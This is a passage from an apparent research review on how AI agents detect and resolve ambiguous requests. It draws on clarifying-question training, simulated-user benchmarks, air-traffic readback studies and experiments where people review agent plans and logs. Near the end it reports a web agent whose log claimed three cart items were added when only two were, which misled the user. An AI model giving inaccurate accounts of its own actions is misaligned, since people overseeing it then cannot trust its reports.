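| CLARITI trained without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI trained without the importance score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| No questions, full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI reached 88% of the success rate achieved with full reports, recovering about three-quarters of the drop from 41.6% to 22.4% that occurred when details were hidden. It solved only three more of the 250 problems than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it asked about 40% fewer questions. Of its questions, 26% were about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. Nearly all the benefit disappeared when CLARITI was trained without the answerability score, which reflects whether a user could answer a question. A user can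 share a stack trace, for example, but few could describe the middleware execution order. The training treats the full report as the limit of what the user knows, though a real user may know more or less.

A question may look useful even when the agent would have succeeded without it. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs the agent two or more times from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal. In some runs the agent asks a particular question, and in others it carries on as normal. The difference in average results is the value of asking. *CLEAT* uses these differences to train both the agent and a small controller that predicts which questions are worth asking. It keeps collecting new comparisons during training because a question may become more valuable as the agent gets better at using answers, or less valuable as it learns to manage without them.

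With Qwen3-4B, CLEAT achieved the best average score in all ten test settings. It scored 63.7% on travel planning, compared with 50.5% for the strongest alternative, but led by less than a point in some other settings. When the researchers removed the controller after training, the agent still scored 59.5% on travel planning, so most of the gain came from changes in the agent. The method requires replaying a conversation with the same user and goal, which is easy in a simulation but very difficult with a person, and the researchers tested it only on simulated users.

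Prompting alone can also help agents recognize incomplete requests. In most earlier prompting methods, the agent states how confident it is in its next action, which mixes doubts about the method with doubts about the request. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the agent report the two separately. Before choosing an action, the agent rates how incomplete the request is from 0 to 1, and it asks for clarification if the rating is 0.5 or higher. Across five models, this made agents better at telling incomplete tasks from complete ones, but they still missed many gaps. GPT-5.1 asked about roughly half of the incomplete household tasks and only a tenth of the incomplete shopping tasks.

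The extra instructions also seemed to distract the agents. Average success across five benchmarks fell from 28.6% with the simplest confidence prompt to 27.0% with the new one. In some failed runs, the agent reasoned at length about whether the request was complete and gave little thought to the action itself.

### Simulated users and real people

Almost all of these results depend on a simulated user who knows what the request means. In the REVOIR experiments, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues told the simulated user, "You know what you meant". Real users may forget to mention something, misunderstand the question or reply with a complaint.

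Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, compared simulated users with people. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as assigning drivers to routes. The user knows facts that are in neither the request nor the company's records, such as that one driver must return by 10:00. In 79 sessions, 19 people played the user for an agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and a language model played the same role. After an incorrect plan, the people's replies left out the fact needed to correct it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for the simulated user.

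However, the agent's first plans were impossible to carry out more often with the simulated user (48.5%) than with people (32.9%). After up to two revisions, the rates were 6.1% and 7.6%. People were much less likely to explain what was wrong, but in this small experiment the agent usually found a workable plan anyway. Its success depended partly on people rejecting the bad plans, which they could do only if they noticed the problem.

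Ask2Decide can also measure whether each hidden fact was worth asking about. A plan's *loss* is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody can carry it out. For a hidden fact *h*, let ℓ₀(*x*) be the loss of plan *x* if *h* is false, and ℓ₁(*x*) its loss if *h* is true. The value of knowing *h* is

Δ_h = min over *x* of max{ℓ₀(*x*), ℓ₁(*x*)}

This is the smallest loss the agent can guarantee without knowing whether the fact holds. Like the value of information, Δ_h is zero if the same plan is best whether or not the fact holds. In one task, an agent must choose the most profitable blend of ingredients for candy. A change in the price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but doesn't change the best blend, so an agent that knows the other facts has no reason to ask about that price.

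Tang and colleagues paired facts that change the best plan with similar-sounding facts that don't. They tested four leading models with a simulated user they had adjusted to reply more like the people in their study. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't, so their questions only slightly favored the relevant facts. Between 58% and 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5–28% when they had every fact at the start. The simulated user answers only questions about specific objects, which makes asking harder than it often is in practice. Asking "Any other constraints?" gets no useful reply, although a real dispatcher might well mention the driver.

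The choice of simulated user can change an agent's score as much as a change of model. In SWE-INTERACT, Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of tasks when Opus 4.7 played a demanding developer and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did. With Opus 4.7 playing a more neutral user who revealed requirements readily, it solved 29.3%. In PersonaCUABench, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Agents averaged 0.14 in cases with a contradictory answer and 0.29 in the others. An agent that follows a contradictory answer fails because the user misled it, even if it asked the right question.

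### Users who change or haven't formed their intentions

In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) built simulated users who misstate requests, change their goals without saying so and run out of patience. Each question uses up some patience, and a rejected proposal uses up more. When too little is left, the agent has to act on what it already knows. A question can also lead the user to reconsider the goal, which changes what counts as the right result.

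Asking still helped in most cases, but by very different amounts. The table shows success rates for agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Tasks | No questions | Simple asking method | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 52.5% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| Retail customer service | 49.9% | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| Airline customer service | 46.6% | 55.3% | 59.5% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that asking helps more in customer service because those agents change orders and bookings, where mistakes about the user's intent have larger effects. In online shopping, agents often succeeded without finding out everything the user wanted, and one published method for choosing questions did worse than asking nothing. The researchers also examined sessions from a deployed agent platform. Among sessions where two judges agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user asked for and what they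 intended. This figure is an estimate because the judges worked from records and could only infer what users intended.

Users may also not yet know what they want. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a personal essay with a "unique tone". The assistant asks what kind of tone, but the user can't say. After reading one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, the user realizes that the essay should be revealing but restrained.

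Their simulated user has a tree of preferences that run from vague to specific, such as an animal, then a pet, then a cat. At first the user can express only the vague ones. The user becomes able to express a more specific preference when the assistant raises it directly or shows something that matches it, and near misses can gradually have the same effect. The researchers trained models to uncover as many preferences as possible without writing too much.

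Before this training, the researchers tried simply instructing two models to help users discover what they wanted. Llama 3.1 8B responded mainly with clarifying questions, and its score for preferences discovered in a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen3 8B offered concrete options instead, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. The researchers designed the simulated user to be unable to answer open questions, so these results partly reflect their assumptions. Better evidence comes from a study in which 75 people completed writing tasks. Those who used the trained model were more satisfied and finished faster than those who used the comparison models.

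At the start of such a task, the user has no settled intention to check a restatement against. A few short samples can work better, because the user can react to them before the assistant writes the whole piece. But the samples may influence what the user ends up wanting. Kim and colleagues assume the preferences already exist and only need to be discovered, but they acknowledge that people who begin with no direction may form their preferences during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over the result.

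## Stating the request back before acting

A model asks a clarifying question only if it suspects that it might be wrong, and the models in the benchmarks often didn't suspect this. A restatement doesn't depend on that suspicion, because the model just states the reading it has chosen. An agent that has never considered fiscal quarters can still write "I'll total January to March as Q1", which gives the user a chance to object. But the user has to spot the mistake without being asked about it, and a user who skims the restatement has in effect agreed to it.

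Pilots and some hospital staff routinely have to repeat back instructions or results, so there are records of how well people do this.

### Readback in air traffic control and hospitals

When a controller gives a pilot a new heading or altitude, the pilot normally repeats it over the radio, which is called a *readback*. The controller listens for mistakes, and the pilot carries on unless the controller objects.

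Researchers working for the US Federal Aviation Administration counted wrong readbacks in recordings of ordinary traffic. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) gives the figures for control towers, which direct takeoffs and landings. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) gives them for approach control, which guides aircraft into and out of busy airports. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covers aircraft flying between airports, using a smaller sample of ten hours of recordings from 2016.

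| Study | Setting | Instructions | Wrong readbacks | Missed by the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi | Towers | 8,444 | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| Cardosi and colleagues | Approach control | 9,409 | 81 | 32 (40%) |
| Lennertz and colleagues | Between airports | 1,169 | 9 | 2 (22%) |

Pilots made mistakes in fewer than 1% of cases, but controllers missed 41 of the 109 mistakes, or 38%. With so few mistakes, the differences between the settings could easily be due to chance.

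On the approach control tapes, controllers missed 16 of 29 headings that pilots read back wrong, but only 3 of 14 wrong altitudes, perhaps because they assign the same altitudes over and over. One controller told a pilot to fly heading 310 and slow to 210. The pilot read back 310 as the speed and 210 as the heading, and the controller didn't notice. Pilots also generally made more mistakes when instructions were longer. They got 0.7% of readbacks wrong when the instruction contained one piece of information and 3.6% when it contained five, but the rate dropped at six.

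These rates depend heavily on what counts as wrong. In *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009) scored 51 hours of recordings more strictly and found that 67.4% of pilots' responses left something out and 4.0% swapped or substituted details. In *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017) mention another study, which found that 6% of readbacks were wrong and that controllers missed 92% of those. They suspect that the study's different method explains the gap.

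Chen and colleagues wanted software to flag wrong readbacks, so they had to decide which differences matter. In 150 exchanges at Kennedy airport in New York, they found cases where pilots reordered instructions or left parts out and the controller didn't correct them. One pilot didn't repeat an instruction to turn right onto a taxiway, and the controller let it pass, possibly because turning right was the obvious way to reach the destination. A controller can't check a readback just by comparing words, and neither can a user checking a model's paraphrase, since almost every word in it may differ from the original.

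None of these studies shows that readback reduces errors, because none compares flights with and without it. Controllers corrected 49 of the 81 wrong readbacks on the approach control tapes, and some of those corrections must have stopped a pilot from following the wrong instruction. But readback may make pilots less careful. Both of Cardosi's reports describe pilots who are unsure what they heard, read back a guess, and rely on the controller to correct it if it's wrong. Without readback, some of them might have asked the controller to repeat the instruction. The tapes can't show which effect is larger, because each covers an hour at one controller's position and the consequences of a missing readback would usually appear later in the flight.

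Most missed errors seem to do no harm. Chen and colleagues estimate that one runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on a runway without permission, occurs for every 163,000 wrong readbacks that tower controllers miss. This probably understates the risk, because it assumes one wrong readback an hour on every tower frequency. Cardosi found about 0.4 an hour in moderate and busy periods, which would mean fewer missed errors for each incursion.

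A correct readback doesn't guarantee the right action. One pilot on the approach control tapes read back the right radio frequency and then dialed the wrong one, which is an execution error.

Hospital laboratory staff who phone someone with an urgent test result may ask that person to read it back. *Critical insights*, a paper on reporting urgent blood results, cites a study of 121 institutions in which 96% of these calls included a read-back. But in *Critical values notification*, a survey of Nigerian laboratories in late 2015, only 9 of the 38 laboratories that phoned results used read-back. Neither figure measures how many errors the practice catches.

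### Explicit and implicit confirmation

Designers of spoken dialogue systems, such as automated telephone booking lines, distinguish two ways of confirming what a caller said. In *explicit confirmation*, the system states what it understood and waits for a yes or no, as in "You want to leave on Tuesday. Is that right?" In *implicit confirmation*, it includes what it understood in its next question, such as "What time on Tuesday would you like to leave?", and a caller who meant Thursday has to interrupt. Codd's Rendezvous used explicit confirmation. Radio readback is closer to implicit confirmation because silence counts as agreement.

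Explicit confirmation takes a reply every time, even when the system is right. Implicit confirmation takes an extra reply only when the user objects, but it lets more mistakes through. As a rough illustration, suppose a system misreads 20 of every 100 requests and users miss 38% of mistakes under implicit confirmation, as the controllers did. They would object about 12 times and let about 8 misreadings pass. Explicit confirmation would take 100 replies. Even if it caught all 20 misreadings, users would give about 12 extra replies for each additional mistake caught. If the system misread only 2 requests in 100, that number would rise to about 130. Explicit confirmation would probably miss some mistakes too, because people who have said yes 80 times may say it again without listening.

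### Asking only when confidence is low

A system can also switch between the two approaches. Elahimanesh, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Say It or Grab It?*, built ConverseMR, which lets people wearing a mixed-reality headset rearrange virtual panels by speaking. For example, a cook could ask for a floating recipe to follow her to the fridge. A language model, GPT-5.2, interprets each command and rates its own confidence. Above 80%, the system makes the change and states its interpretation in speech and text. Below 80%, or if the command could mean several things, it asks a question first. The user can undo any change.

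In a study with 24 people, the system acted on 89.6% of 988 commands without asking a question. The speech recognizer transcribed only about half of the commands correctly, but the language model used the layout of the room and earlier commands to correct most of the errors. When the model was confident enough to act, its interpretation matched what the participant had asked for in 96.0% of cases.

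If that rate held for all 885 commands that went ahead, about 35 readings were wrong. Participants reverted a change only 15 times. They also corrected changes by giving new commands, but they gave new commands for other reasons too, such as changing their minds, so we can't tell from the logs how many wrong readings they noticed. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the spoken report, because every version of ConverseMR included it. Participants could usually see the panel move, and they may have learned more from that than from the report.

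The value-of-information calculation supports an 80% threshold if a wrong action is five times as bad for the user as having to answer a question. That ratio seems reasonable for a misplaced panel. If emailing the wrong quarterly report to the board is a hundred times as bad as having to answer a question, the agent should act without asking only when it is more than 99% confident. A model's confidence ratings are unlikely to be that precise, so it would be safer to confirm such steps every time.

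### Answering several readings at once

A restatement presents one reading, and a user who rejects it may still have to explain the right one. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained models to list up to five readings of a question, each with its own answer. In one of their examples, a user asks a database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget could apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers, so the model should write one query for each reading, and the user picks the one she meant.

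The training uses reinforcement learning and needs only a set of right answers for each question. Nobody has to write out the interpretations. The training program pairs each of the model's answers with at most one right answer, in whatever way gives the highest total similarity. For database queries, the similarity is 1 if two queries return the same results and 0 otherwise. The reward then depends on whether the question is ambiguous:

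- For an ambiguous question, the total is divided by the number of right answers (*recall*). A model that finds one of two valid queries scores 1/2, so it gains by looking for the other.
- For a clear question, the total is divided by the number of answers the model gave (*precision*). A model that surrounds the one right answer with two others scores 1/3, so it gains by leaving them out.

The researchers also repeated the ambiguous examples until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one. Otherwise the model mostly learned to give a single answer.

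The table shows how often each method gave every right answer to an ambiguous question. The trained model had no training examples from the third set.

| Method | Questions about a passage (Abg-CoQA) | Database questions (Ambrosia) | Other databases (AmbiQT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompted to list readings | 45.5% | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, prompted to list readings | 45.5% | 18.3% | 38.2% |
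| Qwen3 4B, trained to list readings | 61.0% | 74.1% | 49.1% |
| The same trained model, asking a question first | 55.3% | 63.4% | – |

The trained model did much better than far larger ones. GPT-5.4 scored at most 16.0% on Ambrosia, and more thinking time helped only a little. Ten samples from an untrained Qwen3 4B with an ordinary prompt never included all the right answers to any ambiguous Ambrosia question, because the model kept using the same reading. This supports the earlier worry that a second model may fill a gap in the same way as the first.

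Listing the possible readings also worked better than asking a clarifying question, but the comparison favors listing. In the asking version, the model writes a question, a simulated user gives every reply that different users might give, and the model answers each one. A reading can be lost at any of these steps. A real user has only one meaning in mind, so they need only one good answer. Saparina and Lapata didn't test whether people prefer a list or find what they want faster with one.

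The list can also include unhelpful interpretations. On clear questions about a passage, the trained model usually included the right answer, but only 40.7% of the answers it gave were right. Some of its interpretations only reworded the question, the same problem McKeown had with paraphrases in 1983.

Giving several answers at once is most useful when there are few plausible readings and each answer is easy to produce and compare, as with a database query. An agent that needs 30 actions to build a quarterly report could build two versions, but it can't retract a version once it has sent it to the board. It could instead list the readings before starting and let the user choose. Saparina and Lapata suggest a similar compromise, in which the user picks from multiple-choice readings or writes something else.

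### From pilots to language models

Neither of these experiments measured how often people notice that a language model has restated their request wrongly. Saparina and Lapata asked annotators whether each interpretation fitted its answer, and the annotators said yes about 90% of the time, but they weren't checking interpretations of their own requests. The air traffic control figures are therefore only a rough guide to how often users would catch a wrong restatement.

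The controllers caught 62% of wrong readbacks, close to the 70% assumed for the user in the quarterly report example. They had several advantages over that user. Listening for mistakes is part of their job, they had given the instruction seconds earlier, and a wrong heading is a different number from the right one. But they were also directing other aircraft as they listened, whereas a user can take time to reread a written restatement.

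The bigger difference is that readback mainly catches mishearing, and a model can't mishear a typed request. Pilots and controllers already agree on what "heading 310" means, so a pilot who repeats it correctly has almost certainly understood it. A model's misreadings come from what the words leave unspecified, so repeating the words correctly proves little.

One participant in the ConverseMR study asked the system to make a panel follow him while he moved. The system made it follow him only while he was moving, but he had expected it to stay with him when he stopped too. A summary such as "The panel will follow you while you move" would have matched both readings, so he would have had no reason to object.

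Expectation makes such mistakes harder to see. Cardosi describes a pilot who was told to change to runway 16 left and read back 16 right, apparently because he expected that runway. A user can make the same kind of mistake by reading the meaning she already had in mind into a vague restatement. A restatement is easier to check if it states a consequence that differs between the possible readings, such as "the panel will stop when you stop".

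## Experiments in which people approve a plan before the agent acts

A plan preview shows what an agent would do based on its understanding of the task, so it could be easier to check than a restatement of the task. Several recent experiments have tested what people do when they can review or edit an agent's plan before the agent acts.

### Editing plans for everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 248 participants. Each participant used an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated tasks: making two currency trades, repaying a credit card, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into a single action, such as a call to a booking service.

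Some participants could rewrite, add, delete or split the plan's steps, while others had to use it unchanged. During execution, some checked each action and could approve it, comment on it or replace it, while others had to accept whatever the agent did. Combining these options gave four groups of 60 to 64 people. Everyone earned a small bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

The researchers picked three tasks where the agent's plan was flawed and three where it was perfect. They rated every plan from 1 to 5, before and after editing. The last four columns show how often each group got a correct result.

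| Task | Original plan | Edited plans (average) | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Currency | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2. Credit card | 3 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| 3. TV repair | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| 4. Alarms | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| 5. Flights | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
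| 6. Japan trip | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, but it helped in the currency task. The original plan there put buying euros and selling dollars in one main step. The agent took only one action per step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, and a tutorial had explained the rule, but few of them ended up with both trades. In the alarm task, the original plan was already right, and letting people edit it made the results worse.

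The plan for the Japan trip was also right, but the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan couldn't prevent this. Participants who checked each action did much better than the others, although more than three-quarters of them still ended up with the wrong trip.

The researchers also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as *calibrated* if a participant trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. About half of the judgments were calibrated in every group, whether or not participants could edit. Someone who trusted all six original plans would also have scored 50%. Among participants who couldn't edit, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan. Those who could edit reported more mental effort and frustration and were less confident in the plans.

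None of the three flawed plans contained a misreading of the request, so these poor results don't show that plan previews fail to reveal misunderstandings. The credit card plan lacked a step to look up the full card number, and the repair plan ended with a step that matched none of the agent's tools. A participant who asked only whether the agent had understood the request could reasonably have approved all six plans. To spot the flaws, participants had to think about how the agent would turn each step into an action. Someone else had also written the requests, so participants had no intentions of their own to compare the plans with.

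Damage to good plans matters more when checking how an agent read a request, because the earlier cost model ignored users who talk an agent out of a correct reading. Suppose a review catches 70% of misreadings. If the agent reads 80% of requests correctly, the review does more good than harm as long as it spoils fewer than 17.5% of the correct readings. If the agent reads 98% correctly, the limit falls to 1.4%. In the alarm task, the success rate was 20 percentage points lower among people who could edit only the plan than among people with no involvement. Users who know what they want would probably do less damage, but with a very reliable agent, even a little damage would cancel out the benefit.

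### Questions followed by a plan

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 24 participants used a Microsoft Excel agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for two tasks that depended on their own preferences. Some created a personal budget and a schedule, while others searched large tables for a vacation and a movie. Each participant did one task in Plan Mode and the other in Act Mode, in which the agent starts editing the spreadsheet immediately.

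In Plan Mode, the agent first asked clarifying questions about anything ambiguous. The researchers instructed it to make an assumption if necessary when the user skipped a question, and to show that assumption in the plan. The plan had at most seven steps of one sentence each. Users could edit the steps directly, request changes in the chat, or run only the first few steps and look at the result.

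The researchers counted the requirements each participant expressed and noted what had prompted them.

| Average per task | Plan Mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements the user volunteered | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Requirements in answer to a question | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Requirements prompted by the plan | 0.7 | – |
| Requirements prompted by the agent's edits | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Conversation turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
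| All conversation turns | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Minutes | 10.4 | 8.8 |

Participants raised about the same number of new requirements in both modes (6.5 and 6.4), but in Plan Mode they raised more of them before the agent touched the spreadsheet. Most of these early requirements came from participants' answers to the questions, which contained almost six times as many requirements as their reactions to the plan. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions. Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and only 2 edited its steps directly.

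The finished spreadsheets were similar. The typical budget made in Plan Mode had 9 features, such as a list of expenses or income sources, compared with 10.5 in Act Mode. After using Plan Mode, 22 participants were very satisfied with their spreadsheet and 19 said it was what they had been aiming for, compared with 23 and 20 after using Act Mode. But participants preferred Plan Mode on nearly every question about the experience, including how well they could communicate what they wanted and steer the agent. The preference was strongest among those who created a spreadsheet from scratch. People who gave many requirements at the start enjoyed Act Mode more.

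Planning reduced later refinement, but each task still took about a minute and a half longer overall in Plan Mode, probably because correcting a spreadsheet is easy and there was little rework to avoid. Plan Mode used less computation, with the agent generating about 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per task, compared with 17,000 in Act Mode.

These figures are averages from a small study, and the researchers report no significance tests or effect sizes. The study also can't show how many misreadings Plan Mode prevented, because a personal budget has no single right version. In Plan Mode, participants may have prevented mistakes by answering questions, while in Act Mode they may have corrected the same mistakes afterwards, which would explain why the spreadsheets turned out alike. The Plan Mode tutorial covered more features, which may have influenced people's preferences. The researchers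 work at Microsoft, which has since released Plan Mode in Excel.

### Seeing, editing and refining plans

*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of seeing a plan from the effect of being able to change it, which neither of the experiments above did. It used a two-armed robot that followed plans written by GPT-5.1. Each of the 35 participants did one kitchen task, such as setting a table, three times. They saw no plan in one version and only its main steps in another. In the third, they could open each step and edit details such as where the robot should put the spoon.

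The editable plan raised participants' ratings of control from 3.15 to 3.50 out of 5 and of transparency from 4.34 to 4.77 out of 7, compared with no plan. A read-only plan of the main steps didn't significantly change either rating. Task success didn't differ significantly between the three versions. Participants found the editable plan more work than the read-only one, especially in the easiest task.

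In every version, participants could watch a simulation of the robot before running it for real. Even without a plan, they could see the spoon land on the wrong side of the bowl and rephrase the request. This may be why the plan did little to help participants succeed, and it suggests that previewing the result can partly replace previewing the steps. The plan did show some people how the robot had interpreted their instructions. One participant found it useful to "see where the task I entered could be shown differently by the system".

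Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, tested whether people could tell a correct plan from an incorrect one. In this preliminary study, 30 participants judged plans for a robot that had to move balls between rooms. They saw where each ball started and had to end up. One planner was a conventional search program that was always right. The other three used GPT-4o, and half of their plans were wrong.

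Participants correctly judged 76% of the basic GPT-4o plans and 88% of the search program's plans. Accuracy also rose to 88% when the plan came with an explanation, but each explanation stated whether the plan was right, and participants read it before deciding. Their 12% error rate despite this is more surprising than the improvement.

In the last version, participants chose which of two steps GPT-4o should rewrite the plan from, then accepted or rejected the new plan. They judged 69% of these plans correctly. Their trust after seeing the revision averaged 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for the basic version. Neither accuracy nor trust differed significantly from the basic version, but the researchers suspect that people who had helped to revise a plan assumed the planner would correct itself and checked the new plan less carefully.

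*Magentic-UI* (2025) is a system for web tasks in which users can revise a plan with the agent until they accept it, and can step in while the agent works. The developers tested it on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks. The agents, based on GPT-4o, answered 30.3% correctly on their own and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about each task, including a human-written plan. The gain can't be credited to planning alone, because the simulated user also helped when the agents got stuck and supplied an answer when they gave none.

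The developers then watched 12 people use the system, but didn't compare success or time with a version that had no planning. Participants often edited plans to add personal preferences, and several wanted the agent to ask more questions when a task left details unspecified. Some were disappointed when the agent didn't follow their changes, so approving the right plan didn't guarantee that the agent would carry it out.

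### Why plausible plans pass review

A plan lists steps and usually leaves out the assumptions behind them. In the Magentic-UI study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. One participant noticed, while the agent was working, that it had assumed the user didn't live in Washington State. A plan such as "find the prices of annual passes and day tickets, then compare the cost of four visits" would have looked right to residents and nonresidents alike, because it doesn't mention where the family lives.

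People are much better at objecting to flaws they can see in a text than at catching flaws they have to check the evidence to find. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, asked 20 professionals to improve a flawed plan for a data analysis and to review a flawed analysis, both without AI. More than half of them raised most of the openly stated flaws. For example, 70% objected to leaving out people who hadn't adopted Copilot, the AI tool the analysis was about. Almost nobody caught the flaws that required checking a claim against the evidence. None of the participants noticed that the analysis reported correlations of about −0.005, practically zero, and then explained what a negative correlation would mean.

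Reviewers also tend to edit what the plan already contains. In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants used the delete-step button 394 times and the add-step button 183 times. Some deletions were correct, since the repair plan did have one step too many, and the counts leave out changes to the wording. But adding a step requires a reviewer to think of something that isn't on the screen, which is harder than doubting something that is. A clarifying question makes this easier by pointing to what is missing, which may be why the spreadsheet users gave so many more requirements in answer to questions than in response to the plan.

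Comparing the plan with the request doesn't help much, because the agent wrote the plan from the request. A plan for the quarterly report would mention sales, quarters and the board, so a user who checked for each would find them all. He et al. think participants trusted flawed plans because the plans had a clear structure and covered most of what the task required. As one participant put it, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

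Users may also not know what a step will make the agent do. A participant in the Magentic-UI study was "quite lenient on the plans" because the system was new and it was unclear how it worked. He et al. suggest showing the agent's expected action beside each step, so users can see what an edit would change.

Adding detail can make a plan harder to check. In one of the robot plans, "5 inches from the center of the table" became the position 0.13, 0.0, 1.1. To check this, a user had to know that the first number was a distance in meters and which direction it referred to. The spreadsheet plans had the opposite problem, because the agent's instructions kept them short and free of technical detail. "Add a table of monthly expenses" is easy to read but doesn't show whether the agent will count a yearly insurance bill in one month or spread it over twelve.

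As with restatements, the details worth adding to a plan are those that differ between plausible readings of the task, such as which months Q1 covers. The agent can choose these details deliberately only if it notices that there are two readings. Otherwise, the user has to rely on the plan happening to include a detail that reveals which reading the agent chose. The agent can also list its assumptions after the work, when it has discovered more of the choices it had to make.

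### Catching misreadings and feeling in control

None of these experiments put misreadings into plans and counted how many people caught them, so the share of misreadings that people catch in a plan preview, *d* in the cost model, is still unknown. The 70% who objected to leaving people out of the analysis match the figure assumed for the quarterly report, but they were reacting to a single, openly stated flaw, and participants had been told to look for problems.

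There is better evidence that people like planning. Participants felt more in control with the editable robot plan, and the spreadsheet users preferred Plan Mode even though their results were no better. Kumar and colleagues cite the same pattern in a study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, where tools for steering an AI data analyst increased people's sense of control but not their performance. In the spreadsheet study, 14 of the 24 participants praised being able to edit or rearrange the steps, although only 2 edited them directly.

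Being able to intervene has some value even if people rarely do it, as with an emergency brake. But it could also encourage overreliance if users who feel in control assume they would have noticed a mistake. There are hints of this in the ball-moving study, but the differences were too small to be conclusive.

A better test would let people choose their own goals, then show some of them a well-written plan based on a misreading of their goals and others a correct plan. Researchers could measure how many people in the first group objected, how long they took, and how many in the second group made the correct plan worse. Giving a third group only the finished result would show whether the mistake is easier to spot in the plan or in the result.

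The agents in these experiments are also weaker than current ones, especially the GPT-3.5-turbo assistant. A current agent would probably make both currency trades even if the plan put them in one step, so the failure to split that step matters less now. But if more plans start out right, unnecessary edits have more chances to do harm. Better agents should also make fewer of the visible mistakes that reviewers catch most easily, so a larger share of the remaining errors may come from unstated assumptions, such as where the user lives or when the company's year begins.

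## Experiments in which people judge an agent's finished work

After approving a plan, a user still has to decide whether to accept the agent's finished work. The quarterly report example relied on a guess that an audit of the result would catch 70% of wrong reports. Several recent experiments have measured how many errors people catch in finished work, and some tested whether people do better when they can also see the assumptions behind the work.

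### Reviewing an agent's log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, the web agent from the planning experiments, which logs its steps with summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit plans, step in, and try again, so the results measure how well the person and the agent did together. One of 9 completed attempts to put a pizza in an online cart was wrong, as were 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes from a website and 10 of 12 attempts at a task about annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

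In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Ticket prices also varied by day, and the three people who spotted this each wanted to handle it differently.

Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, one of them after a prompt from the agent. On a similar task about the Seattle Children's Museum, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in the state. The museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency, so the agent seems to have adopted whichever assumption the website made easier.

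The log could also mislead. In the failed pizza order, the agent had added only two items to the cart, but the log listed three as added, and the participant believed the log.

### Listing requirements and assumptions

The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished run. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the second was a short explanation with links to screenshots. The third listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests to the museum. The third summary lets a reviewer check how the agent understood the task and whether its result is right together.

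| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The 65% and 39% figures represent 15 and 9 of 23 judgments. Each summary had its own set of tasks, with only two wrong answers in each set, so the errors shown with the flowchart may have been harder to spot. People who saw the requirements and assumptions spent over two minutes longer on each answer and returned to the full log more often, which may explain part of their advantage.

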